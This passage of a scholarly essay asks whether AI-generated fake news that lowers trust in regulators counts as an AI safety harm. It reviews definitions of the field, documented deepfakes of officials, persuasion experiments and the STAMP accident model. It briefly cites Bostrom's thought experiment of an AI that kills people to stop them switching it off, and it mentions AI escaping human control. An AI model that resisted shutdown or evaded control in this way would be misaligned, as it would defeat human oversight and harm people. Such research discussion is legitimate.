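This reply depends heavily on the judges' estimates and values. Suppose one project would prevent 50 deaths caused by false stories about medicines, and another would slightly lower the probability of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people. Lowering that probability by one in a million would save 1,000 lives on average, far more than the first project, but lowering it by one in a billion would save only one. No experiment can yet show which figure is closer to the truth, and a funding panel's choice between the projects depends almost entirely on that figure. The choice also depends on values, because people who count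 future generations would put the loss from extinction far above the number of people alive today.

The uncertainty could bias a panel in either direction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini value work on existing systems partly because it is easier to do and to assess, but this also gives a cautious panel a reason to prefer projects with visible results, even when a project on future systems would do more good. A panel impressed by very large numbers could make the opposite mistake and ignore every modest harm. A broad definition therefore does not ensure that projects compete on merit. A funder could reduce the problem by considering all harms from AI while reserving a fixed part of its budget for catastrophic ones.

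Kasirzadeh answers two other defences of the narrow view. The first is that present-day fixes will not scale to superintelligent systems. She replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps; for example, early aircraft inspections developed over decades into today's airworthiness rules. This is persuasive for failures that people can survive and learn from, as engineers did with plane crashes, but nobody could learn from an extinction. The second defence is that the prospect of extinction attracts attention and funding. She accepts that this focus is valuable until it crowds out other research or weakens public trust in AI governance, and she thinks visible short-term results could sustain support for long-term work.

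Researchers dispute whether the focus on extinction crowds out other work. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, finds the claim that it does largely unsupported, and mentions suggestive evidence that attention to existential risk can raise attention to other risks. These findings also weaken the opposite fear, that including fake news in AI safety would draw attention away from extinction. But even if attention to one risk can raise attention to others, a grant or a year of an expert's work can go to only one project.

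Researchers who study existential risk could call their field "existential safety" and leave the name "AI safety" to everyone else, but that would not end the argument. Harding and Kirk-Giannini intend their objections to apply to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name, because such a discipline would still divide researchers who could learn from one another.

### How eroded institutions could lead to catastrophe

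Fake news that erodes trust in regulators might count as a safety harm even under a narrow definition of AI safety if the loss of trust could contribute to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the most developed account of how that could happen. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Most writing on AI treats such a catastrophe as decisive, meaning that one abrupt event causes it. A well-known example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, then turn their bodies into paperclips.

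Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative path, on which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares it to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage. To explain how small disruptions could combine, she borrows from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance in one place spreads through connections to others, and the effects then amplify each other, for instance when one AI system builds on another's error. If the whole system passes a critical threshold, a small push can change it suddenly.

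Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and synthetic documents have undermined the authorities people once relied on to check facts. Surveillance, mass unemployment and insecure household devices have added further strain. Then AI-driven cyberattacks black out power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, and distrust from years of disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

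Regulators would fit easily into this story. If years of invented scandals left few people willing to believe a medicines agency, little might happen until a pandemic arrived and the agency had to persuade people that a new vaccine was safe. The loss of trust would have done limited damage at first, but it would have removed a defence that people later needed.

To bring the regulator case within a narrow definition of AI safety, Kasirzadeh's argument would need evidence that the losses of trust accumulate. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries within a worsening trend, but if confidence in an agency returned within months of each false story, the losses would not accumulate. The argument would also need evidence that other parts of society depend on this trust, so that losing it weakens them, and that AI-generated stories account for enough of the loss to matter.

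The collapse would also have to be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more connected. Her example is COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This shows how quickly a crisis can travel, but not that recovery is impossible, since most of those economies and supply chains recovered.

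She acknowledges that researchers still need ways to identify the thresholds, early warning signs that a system is approaching one, models they can test against history and experiments, and methods for calculating how several small risks combine. She nonetheless sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one. Even if she is right, fake news about regulators may not contribute much to that path. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* uses accumulative reasoning to include declining shared prosperity and impaired learning in AI safety. If every harm that might weaken society qualifies, the narrow scope becomes almost as wide as the broad one, so anyone who wants to keep it narrow needs evidence that a particular harm contributes more than most before counting it.

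A weaker version is easier to defend. Kasirzadeh suggests that the accumulative path could also apply to catastrophes that are not existential. A pandemic that killed millions more people because they no longer believed an honest medicines agency would be a catastrophe even if civilisation recovered. The Catastrophic Conception covers catastrophic harm as well as extinction, so it could include the regulator case, but this would still require evidence about a particular regulator.

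### How divided the researchers are

The dispute became prominent in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow and colleagues recount that another group of researchers criticised the letter for drawing attention to speculative risks and away from harms that AI companies were already causing.

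In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a short article published in *Science* in July 2023, Lazar and Nelson pointed out that major AI companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and called for a sociotechnical approach. Fearnley and Habli quote their warning that companies and governments have used digital technology at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and their conclusion that "making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too".

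This definition would cover the regulator case more fully than the Safety Conception does. A regulator that can act independently of ministers and companies helps protect the values Lazar and Nelson name, and an interest in democracy makes it hard to ignore whether the regulator's power is legitimate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Lazar's work as their example when they say that questions of power and legitimacy are not naturally about harm reduction.

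Politicians soon adopted similar language. In a November 2023 speech, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said governments must address the "full spectrum" of AI risk, including threats to institutions. Chen (2023) observed in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that the speech still tied policy firmly to the idea of safe AI.

Views on a broad definition of AI safety do not divide along professional lines. Fearnley and Habli quote John Tasioulas, director of an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complaining that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The technology investor Mike Solana told Semafor that people were deliberately confusing existential risk with arguments about diversity in AI-generated images. Both think the word "safety" has come to cover too many things.

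Bristow and colleagues describe the supposed war between ethics and safety as a caricature, although they find some real differences behind it. The most important is over how likely an AI system is to escape human control, and most of the disagreement about urgency and money follows from that. The camps also tend to differ in values. One seeks the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future people, while the other gives priority to those who already bear the worst burdens. None of these differences requires anyone to reject the regulator case, since a researcher can think an AI takeover is likely and still accept that false stories about a medicines agency do harm.

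Published research seems to focus less on catastrophe than the public debate does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks in the 383 papers they reviewed into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that cause a model to make mistakes. They conclude that AI safety already covers a wide range of practical problems and call for a pluralistic conception of the field. This only partly conflicts with the findings of Ahmed and colleagues, who studied people in a community that identifies with AI safety, not published papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find many papers on the reliability of ordinary machine learning.

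None of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's eight types is misinformation or damage to public institutions. They built the types on an existing DeepMind classification, which may partly explain the omission. A pluralistic field could include the regulator case, but the papers they reviewed give little evidence that safety researchers had studied it by 2023.

Roytburg and Miller measured the division by studying who writes papers with whom. They chose co-authorship over citations because it shows active collaboration more directly, though they acknowledge that it cannot show whether researchers read and learn from one another's work. They found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one camp, but 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the study had used terms from both safety and ethics.

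They also found that a chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% in a network of the same shape with randomly assigned labels. So there is a barrier between the camps. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected this way, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to connect to safety researchers than to one another. Fragmentation within ethics may be as much of an obstacle to joint work as hostility between the camps.

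Roytburg and Miller also found that 58.0% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics pass through the best-connected 1% of authors, and they infer that contact between the fields depends on a few people. But the figure was 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a general feature of research networks, in which a few people write with very many others.

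Their method also shows how easily wording can decide where the regulator case belongs. They classified papers partly by keywords, with "misinformation", "disinformation" and "deepfakes" on the ethics list and "AI misuse" on the safety list. The same research on forged letters from a medicines agency could count as ethics if the abstract mentioned disinformation, as safety if it mentioned AI misuse, and as mixed if it mentioned both.

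### Severity, kind of harm and method

The arguments above combine three independent disagreements: how severe a harm must be for AI safety to cover it, whether damage to trust or democracy counts as well as injury, and whether only engineering and technical work qualifies as AI safety. The Catastrophic Conception is strict about severity but flexible about the kind of harm, since it would count a permanent loss of human control even if nobody died. Traditional safety engineering is strict about the kind of harm but covers fairly small ones, such as a broken arm. That is why Fearnley and Habli can treat both systemic injustice and existential risk as recent extensions of an older idea of safety. Each position below gives its own answer on the regulator case.

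| Position | What qualifies | The regulator case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Research that aims to reduce any harm from AI | Included if the story is false and the regulator deserves trust |
| Catastrophic Conception, decisive path | Work on sudden catastrophes from advanced AI | Excluded |
| Catastrophic Conception, accumulative path (Kasirzadeh) | Also work on gradual damage that could end in catastrophe | Included only with evidence that the lost trust builds up and matters |
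| Engineering Conception | Work that uses the methods of safety engineering | Includes hazard analysis of a chatbot, excludes most surveys of public trust |
| Sociotechnical view (Lazar and Nelson) | Work on risks to rights, justice and democracy as well as technical failures | Included, probably along with questions of legitimacy |
| Pluralistic view (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh) | A wide range of risks and methods | Possible in principle, though not among the risk types they found |

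The Engineering Conception fits the regulator case worst because it separates work that has to be done together. An engineer can list lost trust as a hazard, but only someone who studies public opinion can say how often a false story causes it. If the engineer's work counts as AI safety but the opinion research does not, a safety programme could fund the list and never find out whether the hazard is real.

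The Safety Conception is the better starting point for a funder or government institute, provided it reserves money for catastrophic risks and requires evidence that the regulator deserves trust. These conditions address the most serious weaknesses in the argument for the Safety Conception. A laboratory team that works to prevent catastrophes has reason to use a stricter definition, but it could still take on a false story about a medicines agency during an epidemic if the evidence showed that many people would die because of it. All of these definitions are less helpful to a product engineer, because they classify research and do not set a tolerable level of risk. Habli and McDermid's comprehensive approach remains more useful for that.

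## Checking that AI fake news reaches regulators and lowers trust in them

Nearly every position that includes the regulator case sets a condition that has to be checked against evidence. The Safety Conception requires a harm that researchers could measure, and option 5 requires the lost trust to cause an injury. A safety team therefore has to check whether AI-generated fakes about regulators reach people, and whether those people then trust the regulator less. Fakes that name or imitate regulators are now well documented, though how many people see them is often uncertain. There is much less evidence that they lower trust, and it comes mainly from experiments about politics, news and conspiracy theories.

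### Fraud that borrows a regulator's name

Many of the recorded deepfakes are advertisements for bogus investments, usually featuring the governor of a central bank. Deepfakes are AI-made video, audio or images in which a real person seems to say or do something that never happened. Many central banks are regulators because they supervise commercial banks as well as setting interest rates.

The Rakyat Post's *Bank Negara Flags Deepfakes Impersonating Its Governor* (2026) lists cases from five countries. Fraudsters used deepfakes of the Romanian central bank's governor to promote an investment platform in February 2024 and again in February 2026. Another deepfake showed the governor of Luxembourg's central bank beside a journalist, praising an investment "project". Italy's central bank complained to the judicial authorities after fake videos and articles showed its governor endorsing financial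 products. Sri Lanka's central bank warned the public in March 2025, and Lanka Newspapers' *Central Bank Sounds Alarm Over AI-Deepfake Videos Impersonating Its Governor* (2026) reported another warning in November 2026. Xinhua's *Brunei central bank warns public against AI-generated scam videos* (2026) describes a scam in which a fake government official claimed that a scheme met the central bank's standards. The bank, which regulates Brunei's financial sector, had never assessed the scheme.

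The Malaysian case embarrassed the regulator more. In May 2026 scammers circulated a fake video of Bank Negara's governor, Abdul Rasheed Ghaffour, fighting with a guest during a television debate about loans and inflation. According to The Rakyat Post's *Bank Negara Governor “Caught Fighting A Guest”* (2026), he told the public in his own video, "What you see online is not necessarily true". By September the bank was warning about fake advertisements again.

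None of these reports records how many people saw the fakes, how many lost money, or whether anyone trusted the central bank less. This kind of fraud depends on public trust, because a governor's endorsement won't persuade people who think he is dishonest. Trust might still fall later if victims blame the central bank, or if viewers who have heard many warnings doubt the next genuine video, perhaps one about a failing bank. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. The fraud takes people's money whether or not they keep trusting the regulator, so a safety team can list it as a hazard without deciding whether lost trust in regulators counts as a safety harm.

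### Invented decisions and findings

Other fakes report decisions or findings that a public body never made. The best-documented example is a video that appeared three days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025 and imitated the evening news of RTÉ, the national broadcaster. In it, an AI-generated newsreader reported that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and an AI-generated Connolly confirmed it. A fake correspondent then said that Friday's election was "now cancelled" and that her opponent, Heather Humphreys, would win automatically. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reported that Meta removed the account behind the video for breaking its rules.

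Reports differ on how many views the deepfake of Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential race received. Pinsent Masons' *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights* gives more than 30,000 before removal. The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* gives more than 160,000, which may be the total for a series of fakes. Art O'Leary, who heads Ireland's electoral commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin, told a parliamentary committee that his office had caught the video "within minutes" and that Meta had cooperated, according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. Roscommon Herald's *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says* reports that her campaign also reported the video to the platforms and asked for its immediate removal. Even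 so, it circulated overnight and drew tens of thousands of views before Meta removed it, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake': Condemnation of AI video falsely showing Catherine Connolly ending campaign*.

The closest evidence to a measured effect on trust is in Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026). It describes a survey of the same 1,312 people at the start of the campaign, in election week and just after the vote, which Connolly won. Afterwards, 72% thought elections were well managed and 71% thought election officials were fair. Some of these indicators had fallen since the November 2024 general election, but the commission does not link the fall to the video, and there were other possible causes. A record 12% of ballots were invalid, and 27% of the people who had spoiled theirs complained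 that the candidate selection process was unfair.

The video probably reached too few people for this survey to detect an effect. Ireland has about 3.6 million registered voters, so even if each of the 160,000 views came from a different voter, fewer than 5% saw it. About 58 members of the panel would then have seen it. If a quarter of those stopped believing that officials were fair, the national figure would fall by about one percentage point, which is less than the survey's margin of error. The second round of interviews ran from 17 to 23 October and the video came out on the 21st, so if that round included the trust questions, researchers could run a finer test by comparing answers from before and after the video appeared. That comparison would also pick up the effect of the news coverage, which reached far more people than the video.

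The fake did not accuse the commission of anything. A voter who believed it would have stayed at home but might still have trusted the commission completely. Most voters also had other ways to find out that the election was going ahead. In Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 77% of those surveyed had heard about the election on television or radio.

In July 2025 a forged letter announced the resignation of Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates and supervises banks. Bowden's *Fed chair Jerome Powell resignation letter fake appears to dupe Trump-boosting Republican* reported that Mike Lee, a US senator, celebrated the news online and then deleted his post. Lead Stories' *Jerome Powell Did NOT Write a July 22 Federal Reserve Resignation Letter* (2025) concluded that AI had "most likely" produced the letter. The episode shows that a fake can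 reach a legislator who helps oversee the regulator.

Accident investigators do not make rules, but aviation authorities act on their findings. After an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, a forged preliminary report circulated among people who work in aviation. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm involving AI, AI had generated the document using details from a 2024 incident on a LATAM flight. News sites ran stories based on it before the Indian government called it a fake. The Air Current's *AI slop fills the information void of Air India crash investigation* found two forged reports, one blaming an electrical fault and the other a pilot's seat that moved. Its journalist produced similar documents with ChatGPT. As late as 12 July, *Fake AAIB Report Blaming 'Mechanical Failure' For Air India AI-171 Crash Circulates* (Suryavanshi,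 2025) reported an official denial of a version spreading on WhatsApp.

These forgeries could damage trust later. Someone who has read a technical-looking report of an electrical fault may suspect a cover-up when the investigators publish a different finding. This is plausible, but no one has tested it.

### Attacks on a regulator's honesty

Few documented cases so far resemble that of the campaigner who forges evidence that a medicines agency hid deaths. The closest is from India, and it also shows why the effect of a fake is hard to isolate. In September 2026 a newspaper investigation reported dissent inside India's Election Commission. The commission replied that all its decisions had been unanimous (Singh and Savyasachi, 2026, *IE investigation*). Within days a forged letter announced the resignation of the chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar. The commission dismissed it as a fake,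 according to the Hindi news outlet Jagran (2026), though it is not clear that AI produced the letter. If a poll had found lower trust in the commission that month, it could not have separated the effect of the letter from that of the real controversy.

Fakes can also favour a regulator. In October 2026 a video circulated of a young woman defending Kumar against protesters who wanted him removed. The Quint's *AI-Generated Video Falsely Shared as Gen-Z Girl ‘Destroying CJP With Facts'* (2026) showed that it was made with Google's AI tools. If the protesters' complaints have merit, a video like this could lead people to trust the commission more than it deserves.

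Attacks on regulators may be rare partly because politicians make better targets. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 fact checks that the British charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. More than half concerned content that misrepresented the actions or views of prominent politicians, often by faking an announcement by the prime minister of a new fine or charge. The study was funded through the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund.

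For each claim, the researchers checked whether it was substantially false, whether acting on it would matter, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people had the means and motive to act. Only 46 of the 112 claims met all four conditions. Of the rest, 17 were only narrowly inaccurate, 19 concerned something unimportant, 24 convinced too few people, and 6 convinced people who were unlikely or unable to act.

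Loss of trust in regulators is not among the eight kinds of harm the study identified. The closest is loss of trust in the police, which has three entries. Two were images of officers kneeling in front of a group of Muslims, and the third was a video of a soldier berating a policeman. The entry most relevant to a medicines regulator is a fake video of a real public health expert promoting menopause supplements, which is fraud rather than an attack on the regulator.

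Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking, so the study's 112 claims are not a random sample. For only 33 of them were its fact-checkers certain that AI was involved. The researchers used the content, the audience's comments and earlier research to judge the potential for harm, and did not measure whether anyone's trust fell.

They also mention a case in which AI misled the public body itself. In January 2026 the chief of West Midlands Police apologised because his force had relied on an AI error to justify banning fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match. People had good reason to trust the force less after that, so any lost trust would not fit the regulator case even if the force were a regulator.

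### How far conversation with an AI changes minds

Experiments are needed to measure how a fake affects trust, because news reports cannot show this. The largest experiments test conversations with AI instead of fake documents. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers compared their agreement with a statement on that issue to that of people who had not received the model's arguments. The most persuasive set-up moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

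Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Personalising the arguments and using a larger model made less difference. The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims made by the models and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. So a campaigner would not need the most advanced model to argue effectively against an aviation authority, and training or instructing the model to be more persuasive would probably add false statements to its arguments.

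In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had participants talk to a model that argued for one of the leading candidates in an election in the United States, Canada or Poland. In the American experiment, with 2,306 people, the model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

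Both studies measured opinions about policies or candidates, not trust in regulators. A person can change her mind about a tax without thinking any less of the tax authority. Trust might change less than an opinion on an unfamiliar issue, because it involves a judgement about honesty and competence that may have built up over years. It could also change more, since most people have never thought much about their medicines agency. The participants had agreed to a conversation of several minutes, while someone scrolling past a fake report may look at it for a few seconds.

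Conspiracy theories are closer to the regulator case because many of them accuse a public body of hiding something. The best-known experiments on them used AI to reduce false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. *Just the Facts* (2026) adds new experiments and analyses them together with the earlier results, again comparing belief before and after a conversation with belief in a control group. These experiments measured belief in a particular theory, but not whether participants came to trust the accused body more.

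### Doubt about what is real

A fake may do damage even when nobody believes it. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in the UK one of three versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Two were short clips that did not reveal the video was fake, and the third was the full video, which did. The short clips did not make people more likely to believe that Obama had said the words, but they left more people unsure. Those who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the technology, summarises this as a loss of trust in news, but the study measured trust in news on social media specifically. Trusting that news less may even be sensible, and it is very different from losing trust in a regulator such as the Electoral Commission.

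John Ternovski and colleagues (2022) found in two survey experiments that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos, and no better at spotting fake ones. Practical training seems to do better. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five kinds of teaching, such as pointing out common visual errors or letting people practise with feedback, on 1,200 Americans. The teaching improved their ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real ones. The studies differ in several ways, including that the first used video and the second used still images, but they suggest that a central bank should show people how to check a video and not just warn them about fakes.

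The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that general doubt gives people with something to hide. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can claim that it is fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to international criminal trials, where a commander might say that someone had cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if the judges reject it, because they have to deal with it first.

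*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines a recording's credibility as the probability that it is genuine, given what the viewer knows, and the liar's dividend as one minus that probability. Suppose viewers cannot tell fakes from real recordings by looking, and believe that 5% of recordings of officials are fake. They will then give an official's denial of a real recording a 5% chance of being true. If they come to believe that 30% are fake, that chance rises to 30%, even if the actual share has not changed. A regulator's own warnings can therefore increase the dividend by making people think fakes are more common.

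Trust in regulators could fall or rise if people can dismiss genuine video as fake. A food company might dismiss an inspector's real video of rats in its kitchen, which would weaken an honest agency. But an official filmed taking a bribe could call the film a deepfake, and the agency might then keep trust that it should lose.

*The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues (2025), tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The false claim raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text, but mostly not when participants could watch a video of it. Much of the data dates from before convincing AI video became cheap, so video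 may protect less against such claims now. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines public reactions to real and alleged deepfakes in Sudan's conflict. It distinguishes deepfakes, which lead people to believe something false, from allegations that a recording is a deepfake, which encourage a general scepticism that leads people to reject the truth. People in Sudan have limited trust in institutions, so reactions there may differ from those elsewhere. Neither study measured trust in a regulator.

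Alarm about disinformation may itself reduce confidence. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, 2024) reports a US experiment in which participants who read indiscriminate warnings about disinformation saw it as a greater threat, were less satisfied with democracy and were more supportive of restrictions on speech. The study measured satisfaction with democracy as a whole, so it does not show that the warnings lowered trust in any regulator.

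Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite this result as evidence that false content harms society, because people who think disinformation is widespread are less satisfied with democracy. Sceptics cite it as a reason to talk about disinformation less. The experiment supports the sceptics more directly, since it varied the warnings and not the amount of disinformation. It also suggests that a safety team could reduce confidence in a regulator by publicising the threat to it.

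### The sceptics' evidence and newer systems

Many political scientists doubt that false content changes much, partly because people see little of it. Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow (2017) estimated that the average American saw and remembered about one fake news story in the months around the 2016 US election. To change the result, one such story would have needed to be as persuasive as 36 television advertisements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on this study to add that exposure is concentrated among people who are already persuaded. If that is right, most readers of a story about a corrupt electoral commission already thought it was corrupt.

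Sceptics also point to weak effects on behaviour. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2017) reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mailings, and found an average effect of about zero on votes in US general elections. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) found that fake news raised belief in the false claims it contained but had no measurable effect on several other political attitudes and behaviours.

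A study by Katherine Ognyanova and colleagues (2020) is more relevant to regulators because it measured trust in institutions. The researchers recorded volunteers' web browsing around the 2018 US midterm elections and surveyed them before and after. People who had visited fake news sites came to trust the mainstream media less but political institutions more, particularly if they were conservatives or moderates. Republicans held the presidency at the time, and most of the stories favoured their side. This association does not prove that the stories caused the change, but it is a reason not to assume that fake news always lowers trust in government.

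Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute counted only 27 viral pieces of AI-enabled disinformation across the UK, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and found no evidence that AI had changed the results. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

The figures on reach are already out of date. Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of the fact checks Full Fact published from January 2025 to March 2026, compared with 8% a year earlier. Of the 112 items that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied, 22 had at least a million views, but more than half of those 22 had little or no potential for harm. For example, 1.8 million people saw a fake video of a cruise ship dumping sewage, but the comments were overwhelmingly sceptical. So the number of fakes has grown much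 faster than the evidence that people believe them.

*UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the UK's Electoral Commission used an AI system to check about three million posts for fakes during the local elections of May 2026. The system flagged 147, and staff judged ten of these seriously misleading, or about one in 300,000 of the posts checked. The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said the ten had no "giant effect", but predicted that a video like the Irish one would move a significant number of votes in a British election. The pilot gives the sceptics some support, but it counted only what its system could recognise, and local elections attract less interest than a general election.

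This kind of count could miss automated accounts altogether. In January 2026 Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues argued in *Science* that groups of AI agents could soon maintain many false identities, remember earlier conversations and coordinate their posts. If a thousand such accounts each said they no longer believed the medicines agency, no post would contain a forged document or a factual claim that anyone could check, but together they might convince readers that distrust is normal. The article makes a forecast based on what the systems can do and does not measure any loss of trust. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues already see signs of an organised or at least a copycat operation in the fake announcements attributed to the British prime minister, which followed a near-identical template.

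The sceptics' evidence also comes mainly from contests between parties, where most people have already chosen a side. Few people have a firm opinion of their aviation authority. Readers would be less resistant to a false story about it, but fewer people would be interested in reading it. The existing studies cannot show which effect matters more.

### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have shown people an AI-generated false story about a named regulator and then measured their trust in that regulator. The closest precedent, *Do I Think BLS Data are BS?* (Katherine Levine Einstein and David Glick, 2015), predates generative AI. In that experiment, some Americans read a claim that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official unemployment figures, had manipulated them for political reasons. Those people then reported less trust in government,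 including in institutions unrelated to the claim. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who were first asked whether they believed the claim. The bureau is a statistical agency, not a regulator, but it is also an arm's-length body, and the experiment shows that an accusation alone can lower trust.

A test of the regulator case could start from this design. The researchers would pick a regulator with a good record on the matter in question, and have independent experts confirm it, because otherwise a fall in trust might not be a harm. They would then assign participants at random to read one of several items:

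- an AI-generated report that the agency had hidden deaths from a medicine
- a version of the same accusation by a human writer
- the AI-generated report followed by the agency's correction
- a general warning about deepfakes
- a true story about a real failure by the agency
- a neutral article about its work

The difference in trust between people who read the AI report and people who read the neutral article would measure the effect of the fake. The human-written version would show how much AI adds to that effect per reader, though AI's larger contribution may be producing more versions at lower cost. The true story is included because trust ought to fall when an agency fails. If people reacted the same way to the true and false stories, their trust would be responding to accusations rather than to the agency's conduct.

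Participants would rate the agency's competence, honesty and reliability separately from 0 to 100 before reading, straight afterwards and a month later. They would also rate an unrelated agency, to see whether distrust spreads. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about 25 points, the researchers would need roughly 390 people in each group to reliably detect a 5-point fall, and about 2,450 to detect a 2-point fall. With six groups, detecting the smaller fall would take nearly 15,000 people, which is well within the scale of the recent persuasion studies.

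The experiment would still overstate the effect in daily life, since participants have to read the story and most people online would scroll past it. Researchers could correct for that by combining the result with an estimate of how many people such stories reach. The ethical constraint is harder to handle, because participants should learn straight away that the story was false, but researchers would have to delay the correction to measure how long the damage lasts without it. They could correct the story on the day and measure trust a month later, but this would only show how much damage remains after a prompt correction.

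## Tracing lost trust to injury and estimating its size

Even if an experiment showed that an AI-generated story lowers trust in a medicines agency, a safety team that counts only core harms would still need to know whether the lost trust injures anyone. Habli and McDermid's option 5 also depends on whether it does. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built an accident model that treats regulators as part of the system that keeps people safe, and safety engineers can use it to trace how lost trust could lead to injury. Evidence about the size of the effect comes mostly from vaccination research, which has measured how false claims change people's intentions and, in a few cases, how lost trust changes their health.

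### The regulator as part of the safety system

Leveson objected to older accident models, which describe one part breaking after another until someone gets hurt, because many accidents happen although nothing breaks. At a chemical plant in England, programmers had set a computer to sound an alarm and leave every control unchanged if it detected a fault. Once, a sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the flow low. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air, although every component had worked as its designers specified.

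In 2004 Leveson published an alternative, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, or STAMP. As *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) explains, STAMP treats accidents as a problem of inadequate control. It represents a system as a hierarchy of controllers, called the safety control structure, which runs from the legislature through the regulator and the company to the person operating the machine. Each level sets limits for the one below, such as a law, a licence condition or a company procedure, and gets feedback from reports and inspections on whether the limits hold. False or late feedback can give a controller an inaccurate picture of what it controls and lead it to the wrong decision.

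In a safety control structure for medicines, parliament gives the agency its powers and budget. The agency licenses drugs, inspects factories and can order a company to withdraw a product. It also tells doctors and patients which drugs work and warns them about dangers. Information flows back when companies submit trial data, doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and the agency answers to parliament.

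The agency controls companies by law, but it controls patients mostly by advice. A warning about a contaminated medicine protects only the people who believe it, unlike the brake on a rotating blade, which works whether or not the operator trusts it. This part of the control structure therefore depends partly on trust, and a forged letter about hidden deaths interferes with it much as a faulty cable would interfere with the brake.

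Lost trust also fits STAMP's definition of a hazard. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past technological disasters, a hazard is a state of the system that comes immediately before a loss when outside conditions are at their worst. Public disbelief in an honest medicines agency is such a state, and an epidemic would create those conditions. An engineer can therefore list lost trust as a hazard without deciding whether it is a harm in itself, which is what option 5 requires.

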